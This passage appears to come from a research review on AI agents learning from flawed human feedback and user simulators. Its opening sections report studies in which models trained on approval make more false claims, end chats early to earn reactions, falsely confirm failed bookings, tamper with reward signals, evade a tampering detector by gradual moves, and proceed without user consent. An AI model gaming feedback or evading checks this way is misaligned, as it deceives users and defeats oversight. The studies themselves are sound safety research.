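El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. A model wrote two versions of each text and was trained on the one the majority preferred. Harmful content, mostly false or misleading claims, became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. When the models were also trained to predict the audience's comments, false claims in Qwen3-8B's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.27%, and disinformation in its social-media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The one exception was Llama-3.1-8B's social-media posts, in which disinformation fell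 from 7.78% to 5.53%.

The extra falsehoods did not always come with much more approval. The trained Qwen model's sales pitches beat the original's in only 50.5% of comparisons. Llama's did better, and when El and Zou showed them to people, they chose the trained model's pitch over the original's 520 times out of 925. This confirms that training made Llama's pitches more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

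Evidence from live products is milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart reaction. They used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train two new versions of the chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% when the prediction had a small weight in training and by 28% when it had a larger one. Scores from the separate helpfulness model fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

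Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye sooner. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the first version and 2.8% in the second. In one example, a trained version answered a greeting with a farewell. Both versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. The chatbot could get more hearts by moving the conversation to the point where users tend to leave them, without changing what users liked.

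Ratings can also discourage an agent from asking questions it needs to ask. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Meta's chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger often gave no thumbs-up after a clarifying question but gave one to the final answer. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions, even though a question may have made the good answer possible. An agent trained on that reward would learn to ask less, regardless of the value the formula gives to asking.

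### How influence differs from a user's own mistakes

Suppose a booking has failed, and the user can see this. She prefers an honest report to a false confirmation but presses the wrong rating button 20% of the time. She gives a thumbs-up to 80% of honest reports and 20% of false confirmations, so training still favours honesty. More ratings make the difference easier to measure.

If the failure is hidden from her, she believes whatever the chatbot tells her and prefers to hear that the booking succeeded. With the same rate of slips, the false confirmation now gets 80% approval and the honest report 20%. More ratings only reinforce the wrong behaviour. Her rating honestly reflects what she believes, whereas a user with something to gain might misreport, but the chatbot produced her belief.

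A user's own error rate can stay the same while the agent learns, so a designer can measure it beforehand and allow for it. But influenced feedback gets worse as the agent finds better ways to influence it, so a check made before training may not be enough. For example, the scores from Han and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions across ten earlier models, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. That correlation did not indicate that training for hearts would make the chatbot less helpful.

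### Judging actions separately

One remedy is to have a person judge each action before the agent carries it out, so that the action cannot affect its own rating. This requires a person at every step. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a version that lets the person respond later. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that answer.

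Suppose a supervisor gives a useful action a score of 5 and a tampering action 0, but tampering adds 20 to the next score the agent receives. An ordinary agent receives 5 for useful work and 20 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, the extra 20 adds 10 on average to the score for whichever action it asks about. It receives an average of 15 for the useful action and 10 for tampering, so it still learns to prefer useful work.

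Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's score, which the agent can change by pushing them. A standard agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Agents trained on approval of the action they had just taken did so in 26% or 18% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm, and decoupling reduced these rates to 12% and 6%. An agent whose reward did not depend on the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the best decoupled agent.

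Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Approval reflects an action's long-term consequences, so the agent can choose the best-rated action at each step without planning ahead. Agents trained this way pushed blocks they came across but did not go looking for them.

The guarantee requires the supervisor to judge long-term consequences accurately, so it still partly assumes truthful answers. In the experiment, the supervisor was a program trained on the true rewards. The guarantee also requires tampering to shift every answer by the same amount. A chatbot that puts the user in a good mood might come close to doing this, but one that lies about a booking probably doesn't, because a user who believes the lie will rate "confirm the booking" above "report an error" even if the chatbot asks about the two separately.

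Other remedies try to catch bad feedback or bad behaviour during training, but a detector has to recognise methods that the agent has not yet discovered. Uesato and colleagues trained a tampering detector that caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not seen before. When they trained a new agent against the detector, the agent learned to move the blocks little by little and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

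Williams and colleagues also added ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the counselling setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

Developers can also limit how strongly they train on approval. Nie and colleagues stopped using predicted user reactions as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate replies for training. They also monitor how often their main reward model, trained mostly on paid annotators' preferences, scores a new chatbot's replies above a comparison model's. For version 12, this figure reached 70.7% while engagement in a live test fell. They now recommend keeping it below 65%. Such a limit requires a separate measure of success, and theirs is engagement, which the chatbot's messages can also influence.

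## How often do users answer badly, and how do language-model agents cope?

The examples so far have used invented accuracy rates. To give simulated advisers realistic ones, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, used results from a trial in which people coached a computer program as it learned a task. People who judged the program's last move were right 48.5% of the time and gave advice on 26.9% of the steps, while those who recommended its next move were right 94.9% of the time and gave advice on 47.3% of the steps.

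### The form of the question

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning. Each student helped a program drive a car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The best rule is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving.

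The researchers explained the solution to everyone beforehand. Each student then had about half a second per step to press a key. Ten pressed yes or no to judge the program's last action, and the other ten pressed left or right to recommend the next one. Advice counted as accurate if it matched the known best policy.

Both groups had heard the same explanation, so the form of the question probably accounts for most of the difference. A student recommending a direction only had to see which way the car was moving, while a student judging the last action had to notice what the program had done, compare it with what it should have done, and press a key before the next step.

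An accuracy of 48.5% on a yes-or-no question could come from guessing or from approving of everything. A student who always pressed yes would be right as often as the program acted well. Bignold and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who trained programs preferred rewarding them to punishing them. An agent learns nothing from a student who guesses or always approves, just as it learned nothing from the users in the A/B example who tossed a coin or always said A.

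In that example, if the user's accuracy were 48.5% and availability 26.9%, the value of asking would be about −1.6. With 94.9% and 47.3%, it would be about +0.2. The same agent, with the same kind of helper, should therefore ask only the second sort of question.

These figures come from ten people per group, each of whom ran a single episode and gave advice on an average of about nine steps. The statistics on the students' own impressions are weaker still. Those who recommended moves felt the program followed their advice better. The researchers called this difference significant, but they had set the threshold at p = 0.1146, the exact p-value of that result. Fügener and colleagues' picture-sorting task gave yet another figure. A designer can't look up a general rate of human accuracy and has to measure accuracy for the question the agent will ask.

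The 2021 study also simulated "pessimistic" advisers by halving both rates. For yes-or-no judgements, this gives an accuracy of 24.2%, so an agent that knew the accuracy could reverse every answer and be right 75.8% of the time. Answers to a question with two options are least informative at 50% accuracy, so the "realistic" adviser was already close to the worst case.

Frequent questions may make users' answers worse. Bignold and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz in which people grew bored and frustrated when a learning program kept asking them questions. Some reported that they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. The formula for the value of asking treats the penalty for asking a question and the accuracy of the answer as separate numbers. If tired users make more mistakes, each question also lowers the value of later questions.

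### When part of the answer goes missing

People also leave things out, as Tang and colleagues' human participants often did. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can cope with incomplete replies and whether training prepares them to do so.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, and two benchmarks. The agent handles orders and returns for a shop in the retail part of τ²-bench, and books restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions in ToolWOZ. A larger language model plays the customer.

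To make the simulated customer's replies less complete, a program splits each reply into sentences and replaces each sentence, with probability 0.2 or 0.4, with a marker for inaudible speech. It leaves the opening message unchanged. For example, a customer might ask to return a water bottle, give the order number and name the card for the refund, but the agent would receive everything except the order number. The simulated customer doesn't know that anything was lost, like a person who believes they have been clear. The task, the customer's knowledge and the reward stay the same, so the missing sentences account for any fall in success.

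Bao and colleagues trained the agents with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that task. Some agents trained with intact replies and others with masked ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4B model completed after training.

| Replies during training | τ²-bench, intact replies | τ²-bench, masking 0.4 | ToolWOZ, intact replies | ToolWOZ, masking 0.4 |
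|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Intact | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Masking 0.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Masking 0.4 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Masking user replies lowers the score of the agent trained on intact replies by 12.7 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 on ToolWOZ. Training with masked replies gave no gain beyond noise. On τ²-bench, agents trained that way lose less from masking, but only because they score lower on intact replies. On ToolWOZ, training at a masking rate of 0.2 appears to help by 2.5 points, but three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1. Mixing intact and masked conversations, or raising the masking rate gradually, did not reliably help either.

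Training with customers who answered clearly also taught the agent to treat a missing answer as consent. The τ²-bench reward depends on the final state of the shop's database, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for permission. When masking removed a customer's "yes", the untrained 4B model asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead in 18%. After training on intact replies, it went ahead in 78%.

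### Why asking more did not help

The customer still knows the missing facts, so an agent should be able to recover them by asking. On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues added a line to the prompt warning the agent that replies might be incomplete. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply. Success rose 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell 1.2 points for the one trained on intact replies, both within noise.

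To measure how much a well-timed question helps, researchers stopped 150 conversations at points where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed, then continued each one in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask the customer once to repeat the message raised it by 4.5 points. Making it ask after every masked reply raised the reward by only 1.3 points, and telling it which booking details were missing raised the reward by only 1.5.

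A later audit found mistakes in the selection of these 150 conversations. In 39, masking had removed no required booking detail, and six more had partly wrong labels. In the remaining 105, restoring the text gained 11.8 points, and one request to repeat recovered 3.0 of those, or about a quarter.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent is willing to ask but does not know which requirement is still open. Their results only partly support this. If that were the whole problem, naming the missing details should have helped much more, although the mislabelled conversations weakened that test. The agent also has to use that knowledge well.

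Model size may also matter. When asked which booking details the customer had not yet provided, the 4B models listed 62–65% of those marked as missing, but also 53–58% of those they had already received. A far larger model, gpt-oss-120b, listed 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those already received. The labels for this comparison came from the same faulty selection, but a gap this wide suggests that larger agents would ask fewer unnecessary questions.

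On τ²-bench, the agents already asked for most of what they needed. During training with masking at 0.4, the agent asked for a removed identifier, such as an order number or email address, in 76% of cases, and 94% of these gaps eventually closed. Lost identifiers explain only about one point of the 12.7-point drop.

### Crediting the turn that mattered

Bao and colleagues' remedy changes how training assigns credit within a conversation. Under GRPO, every turn of a successful attempt gets the same credit, whether the agent asked for a missing date or repeated a failed search. Their method, state-grouped policy optimisation (STAGPO), has the agent write a hidden note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is still missing and what the latest tool calls returned. During training, STAGPO groups turns from different attempts at the same task if their notes describe the same situation,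 and compares how those attempts ended.

In an example they construct, half of the eight attempts at a restaurant booking succeed. Three attempts reach a point where the agent knows the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day. Two of them ask for the day and later make the booking. The third tries to book without it and fails. GRPO gives every turn of the failed attempt a score of −1. STAGPO adds a second term to the turn in question:

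(discounted final reward − average for turns in the same situation) / spread of rewards for the task

The failed attempt has a reward of 0, the average is 0.544 and the spread is 0.5, so this term is −1.09 and the total is −2.09. Training therefore most strongly discourages the decision to book without the day. Because the reward shrinks by 5% for each turn still to come, the method also favours attempts that finish sooner.

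The notes can be wrong, as long as the agent writes the same thing in the same situation. In earlier experiments, Bao and colleagues rewarded accurate notes directly, but accuracy was unrelated to success among attempts at the same task, so the extra reward only added noise. A bonus for recovering lost information also failed, because it rarely differed between attempts.

On ToolWOZ with masking at 0.4, STAGPO raised the 4B model's success from 74.8% to 81.5% and the 2B model's from 72.0% to 76.8%. STAGPO agents had first practised on 33 of the model's own successful conversations, but this practice doesn't explain the gain, since the 2B model reached only 62.5% with the same practice and GRPO training. The results on τ²-bench are harder to interpret. The 2B model rose from 24.0% to 40.6%, but the 4B model's 42.7% was only one point above the best alternative, and STAGPO's reward there gave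 partial credit to failed conversations.

Most of the 4B model's improvement seems to come from better training in general rather than from practice with unclear customers. With masking at 0.4, it completed 80.8% of the ToolWOZ tasks after STAGPO training on intact replies alone, compared with 81.5% after training on masked ones. The 2B model gained more from the masked replies, rising from 72.9% to 76.8%.

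In all these tests, masking hides individual customer sentences, but every sentence that reaches the agent is true, and a marker shows exactly where something is missing. There is no marker when a customer forgets to mention a fact, and an agent given the wrong order number has no obvious reason to ask again. Bao and colleagues say they did not test silent omissions or mistaken users.

### Difficult customers with accurate facts

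A customer can also make an agent's work harder without withholding anything. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drew on marketing research and logs of real chats to build simulated customers with four kinds of awkward behaviour:

- They request services the agent cannot provide, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection.
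- They wander off the subject and complain if the agent ignores their remarks.
- They lose patience when the agent fails or takes too long, and stay angry.
- They send messages that are extremely short or that break off halfway.

A second program tracks which facts the customer has conveyed. If the customer is about to leave without stating one, the program makes them say it. When a message breaks off, the missing part counts as unsent, and the customer sends it later. Another language model then checks each finished conversation, and the researchers rerun any in which a needed fact never came up.

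The agents still did worse. Impossible requests and incomplete messages led them to use their tools badly, while digressions and impatience led them to mismanage the conversation. Small models that Shim and colleagues trained only on cooperative customers improved much less with awkward customers than with cooperative ones.

These customers always supply the facts in the end, so the results show how much a customer's manner alone can hurt an agent's performance. Real customers who behave this way would probably cause more failures, because an angry person may hang up before giving the date. In this test, the researchers would rerun such a conversation instead of counting it.

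### When an honest answer goes out of date

Some users answer truthfully but haven't settled what they want. *ACCORD* (2026) contains 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks with simulated users whose preferences are not all fixed or known at the start. A user may hold back a preference until the agent asks, be willing to give one up at some loss, or want something that isn't available. She may also form a preference only when the agent shows her something new, as when a runner learns that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates and decides she wants them.

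A direct question can't uncover that last kind of preference, because the user has nothing to report yet. The limits a user states can also change. In one scenario, a traveller wants an upgrade to business class for under $150 but would accept $200, which she reveals only after the agent tells her that nothing is available for under $150. In Wang and colleagues' purchasing model, an answer fixes a requirement permanently. An agent built that way would hold the traveller to $150 and might conclude that the trip was impossible.

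The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. With the standard prompt, it scored 0.80 out of 1 on shopping preferences it only had to ask for, but 0.23 on those that emerged during the task. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may do better.

A second prompt told the models to decide before every step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences. This made little difference to the stronger models, but the weaker ones asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. Llama-3.1-70B finished 22.5% of the travel tasks under this prompt, compared with 95.7% under the ordinary one. As in Bao and colleagues' experiments, telling agents to ask more did not help them work out what to ask.

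In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. They took tasks that an agent could complete alone and changed them so that the agent needed the user. Some instructions became ambiguous, some became impossible, and some required the user's approval, for example if a price had gone up. In 210 of the tasks, they combined two or three of these changes.

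The simulated user has a fixed list of questions and correct answers. When the agent asks something, a language model checks whether the question matches one on the list. If it does, the user gives the stored answer in natural wording. Otherwise, the user tells the agent to decide for itself. This also lets the researchers record whether the agent obtained everything it needed.

Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% when it received the user's knowledge at the start, so about three fifths of its failures came from having to get that information from the user. The user in these tasks always answers correctly, and an inaccurate user would presumably cause more failures.

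### When the user says something untrue

The impossible tasks in AppWorld-UL come close to testing how agents handle false claims. A user might ask the agent to return a red shirt that doesn't appear in the order history. To pass, the agent has to check the request against the records, tell the user about the problem and find out what to do instead. The same kind of check could catch a false answer. But once the agent raises the problem, the user's reply is correct by design, as in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark.

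The simulated users in *ACCORD* and in the experiments by Bao and colleagues and by Shim and colleagues don't state false facts either. The planning benchmark by She and colleagues does include false information, but none meant to mislead the agent.

A researcher could use AppWorld-UL to test false answers by changing some of the stored answers and still scoring the agent on the right outcome. The result would depend heavily on which answers changed. The agent can check a wrong order number against the orders on the customer's account, and her earlier purchases may cast doubt on a wrong shirt size. But the records probably contain nothing to contradict a misstated budget.

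Reading the details back to the customer before a purchase would catch only some of these errors. A customer who mistyped her budget will probably notice the mistake, but one who misremembers it will confirm the wrong figure. In Bao and colleagues' study, the agent trained on intact replies often went ahead without the customer's confirmation.

When a user gives a false answer about something only they know, a tester can still assess how much damage the agent risks by acting on it. If the user gives an unusual shirt size, an agent that orders one shirt and checks the fit has handled the answer better than one that orders twenty. A score based only on whether the agent reached the right outcome would not reflect this difference.

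### How closely simulated users match people

Most of these results depend on language models that play the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with human annotators in REVOIR's question-answering tests. The annotators agreed with its decision to accept or reject the assistant's answer in 72 of 89 cases (81%), and with the automatic score for answer quality in 41 of 57 cases (72%).

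Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this a high level of agreement, but whether it is high depends on how often each side accepts an answer. If the annotators and the simulated user each accepted 80% of answers at random, they would still agree 68% of the time. The comparison also covers only whether the user accepts an answer, not whether a person would reply to the assistant's questions as completely or accurately as a program that can read the user's true intent.

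Measured against the annotators' verdicts, the simulated user is wrong about one time in five. An assistant that trusts every correction would sometimes abandon an answer that a real person would have accepted.

Another way to judge a simulated user is to train an assistant with it and see how people like the result. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small model, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

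In a study, 283 participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original, untrained assistant only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57% of the time. Training with the role-playing user had raised the assistant's scores in conversations with that user, but those gains did not carry over to people.

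Using a larger model to role-play the user brought no clear benefit. On a benchmark of real requests, assistants trained with role-playing users of 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the original assistant in 60–63% of comparisons. With fine-tuned users, the figure rose from 68% at 7 billion parameters to 75% at 32 billion. In a preliminary test, Bao and colleagues also found no consistent advantage from using a larger model to simulate the customer.

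Bao and colleagues gained nothing reliable from masked replies under ordinary training, while Suh and colleagues gained from messages modelled on real ones. These results do not necessarily conflict over whether training with imperfect users helps, because the methods and tasks differed. Masking removes facts that the agent needs to earn its reward, so it can make a conversation harder without showing the agent how people behave. Fine-tuning changes what the simulated user says and how, including the confusing turns that real conversations take. Suh and colleagues found their largest gains in open-ended work such as creative writing, and no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

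*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to make simulated users more lifelike without retraining them. For each task, a program generates personas that set how terse, sceptical or forthcoming the simulated user is but leave the user's goal unchanged. A language model repeatedly rewrites this program and keeps versions whose users behave more like people and vary as widely as people do. Human judges who did not know which users were simulated mistook these users for humans 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for ordinary simulated users. Agents trained with them completed 23% more tasks with live users than the default baselines did.

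The method measures how human a simulated user seems by comparing 19 features of its messages with the same features of real users' messages. These include the number of words per turn, the rate of clarifying questions, and how much identifying information the user gives at the start. All 19 come from word patterns and simple message statistics, so none of them measures whether a statement is true. A simulated customer could therefore match real ones on every feature without ever giving a wrong order number.

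## Can an agent learn how far to trust a user's answers?

An agent that knows how often its user is right can weigh each answer instead of obeying it. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) traces how robot planners developed this ability in stages. The first planners relied on an oracle and penalized the robot by a fixed amount for each question. The Human Observation Provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP, then dropped the assumption that the human is always available. Rosenthal and colleagues added a procedure that also estimates a helper's accuracy. In all of these planners, the robot can ask only where it is.

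HARPS lets a search drone ask a person many questions about where its target is. The person watches camera feeds and draws labeled areas on a map, and the drone can then refer to those areas in its questions, such as whether the target is north of the farm. Before takeoff, the drone is given fixed values for the person's accuracy and availability. It uses them in planning to allow for the chance that a question gets no answer or a false one.

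In simulation, the drone caught its target in 82% of flights with a human who was 90% accurate and 90% available, and in 63% without a human. Burks and colleagues then tested wrong assumptions about the human's accuracy by pairing five true accuracies between 30% and 95% with the same five assumed values. The assumed accuracy had no clear effect, although the drone did slightly better on average when it was too low than when it was too high. With 50 flights per pair, a difference in catch rate of less than about 15 percentage points between two pairs could be due to chance. None of the simulated humans made the drone do significantly worse than it did alone.

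The researchers also tested 36 people. The drone alone caught its target in fewer than half of 40 runs. It succeeded 78% of the time when it could ask questions, and 97% when people could also volunteer information. Participants answered only 57% of the drone's questions on average, but how often they answered had no clear relation to success. The drone caught the target sooner with more accurate participants, though accuracy explained only about a tenth of the variation in capture time.

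One participant knowingly gave the drone false information because it kept drifting towards a town with many roads and the participant wanted it to search elsewhere. This worked, but truthfully reporting that the target was not in the town would have worked equally well. The drone's model has no category for deliberately false answers and treats them as random mistakes.

### Reliability as something to infer

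Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, drop the assumption that somebody has measured the user's accuracy beforehand. Their adviser recommends an action σ when the world is in state *s*, with probability

*p*(σ | *s*, λ) ∝ exp(λ*Q*(*s*, σ))

Here *Q*(*s*, σ) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards, and λ is the adviser's reliability. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. An adviser with λ = 0 recommends each a third of the time. With λ = 1 the adviser recommends the best action 67% of the time, and with λ = 5 more than 99%. Like the noisily rational human in the off-switch game, the adviser makes mistakes that lose more reward less often.

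The agent can't observe λ, the adviser's reliability, so it treats λ as part of the hidden state. It considers five values of λ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and keeps a probability for every combination of world state and reliability. After a recommendation, it multiplies each probability by the chance that an adviser of that reliability would make that recommendation in that state. It does the same with its own sensor reading, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

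In the A/B example, suppose the agent gives A a probability of 0.7 and thinks its user is equally likely to be someone who is right 90% of the time or someone who answers by tossing a coin. The user says B. The table gives the weight of each combination of correct option and user type before rescaling.

| | User is 90% accurate | User tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.035 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175 |
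| B is right | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 |

The weights add up to 0.42. The probability of B rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the probability that the user is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.40. If the user had said A, that second probability would have risen to 0.57. The agent therefore trusts users more when they agree with it. This is reasonable if its own beliefs are sound, but an agent that is confidently wrong will learn to distrust the people who could correct it.

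Reliability can also drift, for example because a person gets tired. In the model, λ switches to one of its other values with a small probability at each step. If that probability is 0.05 and the agent receives no further advice, its belief about the adviser is nearly uniform again after about 33 steps.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this on two standard problems. In Tag, the agent chases a moving target and loses points as the chase goes on. In RockSample, a rover uses an imperfect sensor to decide which rocks to collect. The advisers were programs that followed the formula and gave a recommendation at every step. The table shows average scores with a poor adviser (λ = 1) and a good one (λ = 5).

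| Agent | Tag, poor adviser | Tag, good adviser | RockSample, poor adviser | RockSample, good adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Always follows advice | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −8.0 | −3.9 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Infers λ | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

The agent that infers λ does about as well as one that knew the right value from the start. It benefits even from the poor adviser, while an agent that always follows that adviser does worse than it would with no adviser.

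Overestimating an adviser's accuracy does much more harm than underestimating it. In RockSample, mistaking a poor adviser for a good one lowers the score by 8.6, to well below what the agent gets by ignoring advice, while the opposite mistake lowers it by only 1.0. A designer who has to guess a user's accuracy should therefore probably guess low. Pessimism also had a slight advantage in the drone simulations.

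### When each question costs a turn

In those tests, the agent received advice without a penalty. Asmar and Kochenderfer next made the agent ask for it. In Tag, the agent stands still for a turn when it asks, while its target keeps moving. In RockSample, it loses 1 point for each question. A designer can also set a quota on questions, with a counter that the agent can see and use when it plans. To predict an adviser's replies, the agent needs the values *Q*, so the planner first solves the task without the ask action and puts the resulting values into the formula.

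This table shows the scores in Tag, with the number of questions per chase in brackets. The agents could ask any number of questions.

| Agent | Random adviser (λ = 0) | Poor adviser (λ = 1) | Good adviser (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −10.8 (0) | −10.8 (0) | −10.8 (0) |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −15.0 (21.6) | −11.7 (9.2) | −7.3 (3.5) |
| Infers λ, assumes it is fixed | −11.3 (0.3) | −11.0 (5.3) | −7.4 (3.2) |
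| Infers λ, allows for drift | −12.6 (5.8) | −11.1 (6.4) | −7.4 (3.0) |

The agent that assumes λ = 5 asks a random adviser more than 20 questions per chase, because each useless reply leaves it as unsure as before and doesn't lower its trust in the adviser. The agent that infers a fixed λ asks about five questions over 15 chases and then stops asking. It still does slightly worse than an agent that never asks, because it used those turns to learn that the adviser was useless. An agent that allows λ to drift uses more turns this way, because it keeps discounting its earlier evidence that the adviser was useless.

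Drift is worth modelling if reliability changes. When Asmar and Kochenderfer lowered the adviser's λ partway through a run, the agent that allowed for drift adjusted quickly, while the one that assumed a fixed λ kept relying on old evidence. With a quota of one question per chase, both still did worse than the agent without an adviser when the advice was bad.

In RockSample, the agents that inferred λ never asked questions, even when the adviser was almost perfect. An agent that assumed λ = 5 asked the same adviser between two and three questions per trial and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for an agent that never asked. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider not asking rational because, given the agents' initial beliefs, a first question did not seem worth asking. But without asking, the agents could not find out how good the adviser was. Letting them ask a few questions without penalty at the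 start would probably have been worthwhile over a long series of trials.

The method can work even when the adviser doesn't fit the formula exactly. Asmar and Kochenderfer also tried an adviser that gave a direction only when the target was near certain walls. With this adviser, the agent that allowed for drift scored −7.4, well above the −10.8 it would have scored alone. However, all the advisers shared the agent's goal, and none was a person.

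### Learning from checked answers

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The advisers are six small language models, so again not people, and a seventh, central model decides how much to rely on them. After each question, the system checks the advisers' answers against an answer key. It then estimates each adviser's chance of being right on the next question from which adviser gave the answer, what kind of question it is, and what the answer says. The system can therefore learn to rely on an adviser for mathematics without relying on it for science.

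The system uses these estimates to give less weight to unreliable advisers and to decide whether to consult at all. Suppose the central model is right with probability κ on its own and ρ when it has trustworthy advice, and that bad advice lowers its accuracy by δ. It should consult only if the chance that its best adviser is right exceeds

δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

If κ is 0.66, ρ is 0.85 and δ is 0.15, the threshold is 44%. If the central model could manage 80% alone, the threshold would be 75%. This threshold is similar to the break-even accuracy in the A/B example, but Feng and colleagues have the system estimate all the quantities from experience.

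The test replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On the harder group of tasks, the central model, Qwen3-14B, was right 66.5% of the time without advice. When it read the advice without a record of the advisers' past reliability, its accuracy fell from 69.8% with the original advice to 50.6% when all the advice was misleading. With the record, its accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 68.6%, and it went from consulting advisers on 90% of questions to 21%.

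The estimates were less accurate than these results suggest. When an adviser was almost always wrong, the system still put the adviser's chance of being right at around 20%. Feng and colleagues trace this error to their formula, which keeps some noise no matter how much evidence comes in. The error does little harm as long as the system still chooses correctly between consulting the adviser and working alone.

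Checking about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, was enough for a clear gain. That is a small number for a benchmark with thousands of questions and an answer key. But a purchasing agent might need years to collect 170 answers from one manager, and it might never learn which were right.

### Asking what a person can answer

An agent can also get better answers by choosing better questions. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person would like its arm to move, and it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range if she could answer, but she can't tell the two apart.

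Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that a popular method has this flaw built in. The method, called volume removal, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most hypotheses. They prove that it gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. Their alternative scores a question by its information gain, which is

(robot's uncertainty about the reply) − (person's own uncertainty when she replies)

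When the robot thinks both replies to a question are equally likely, its uncertainty is one bit. It gains the full bit if the person is sure to choose the option that fits her preferences, 0.53 bits if she does so 90% of the time, and only 0.03 bits if she does so 60% of the time. It gains nothing from a choice between identical options.

In a study with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Bıyık and colleagues have the robot stop asking when the burden of even the best remaining question outweighs the information gained. They measure this gain in bits, but some of what a robot learns about a person's tastes may never affect a decision.

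The method can only avoid questions that are hard according to its model of the person, and in that model people make mistakes when two options are close in value. "What is your delivery limit?" would count as easy, so the method wouldn't avoid it, and the manager who misremembers the limit would give the wrong answer without hesitation.

Letting people say "I don't know" helps with another kind of error, guessing. Suppose a user knows the answer to the A/B question 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Her accuracy is 80%, and the value of asking her is zero. If she says "I don't know" instead of guessing, her availability drops to 60% but her accuracy rises to 100%, and the value of asking becomes 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8. The value rises, even though she knows no more than before, because the agent can now tell when she knows the answer.

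Bıyık and colleagues give users an "About Equal" option, which the robot takes as evidence that the two choices are close in value for that person. In their simulations, this option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

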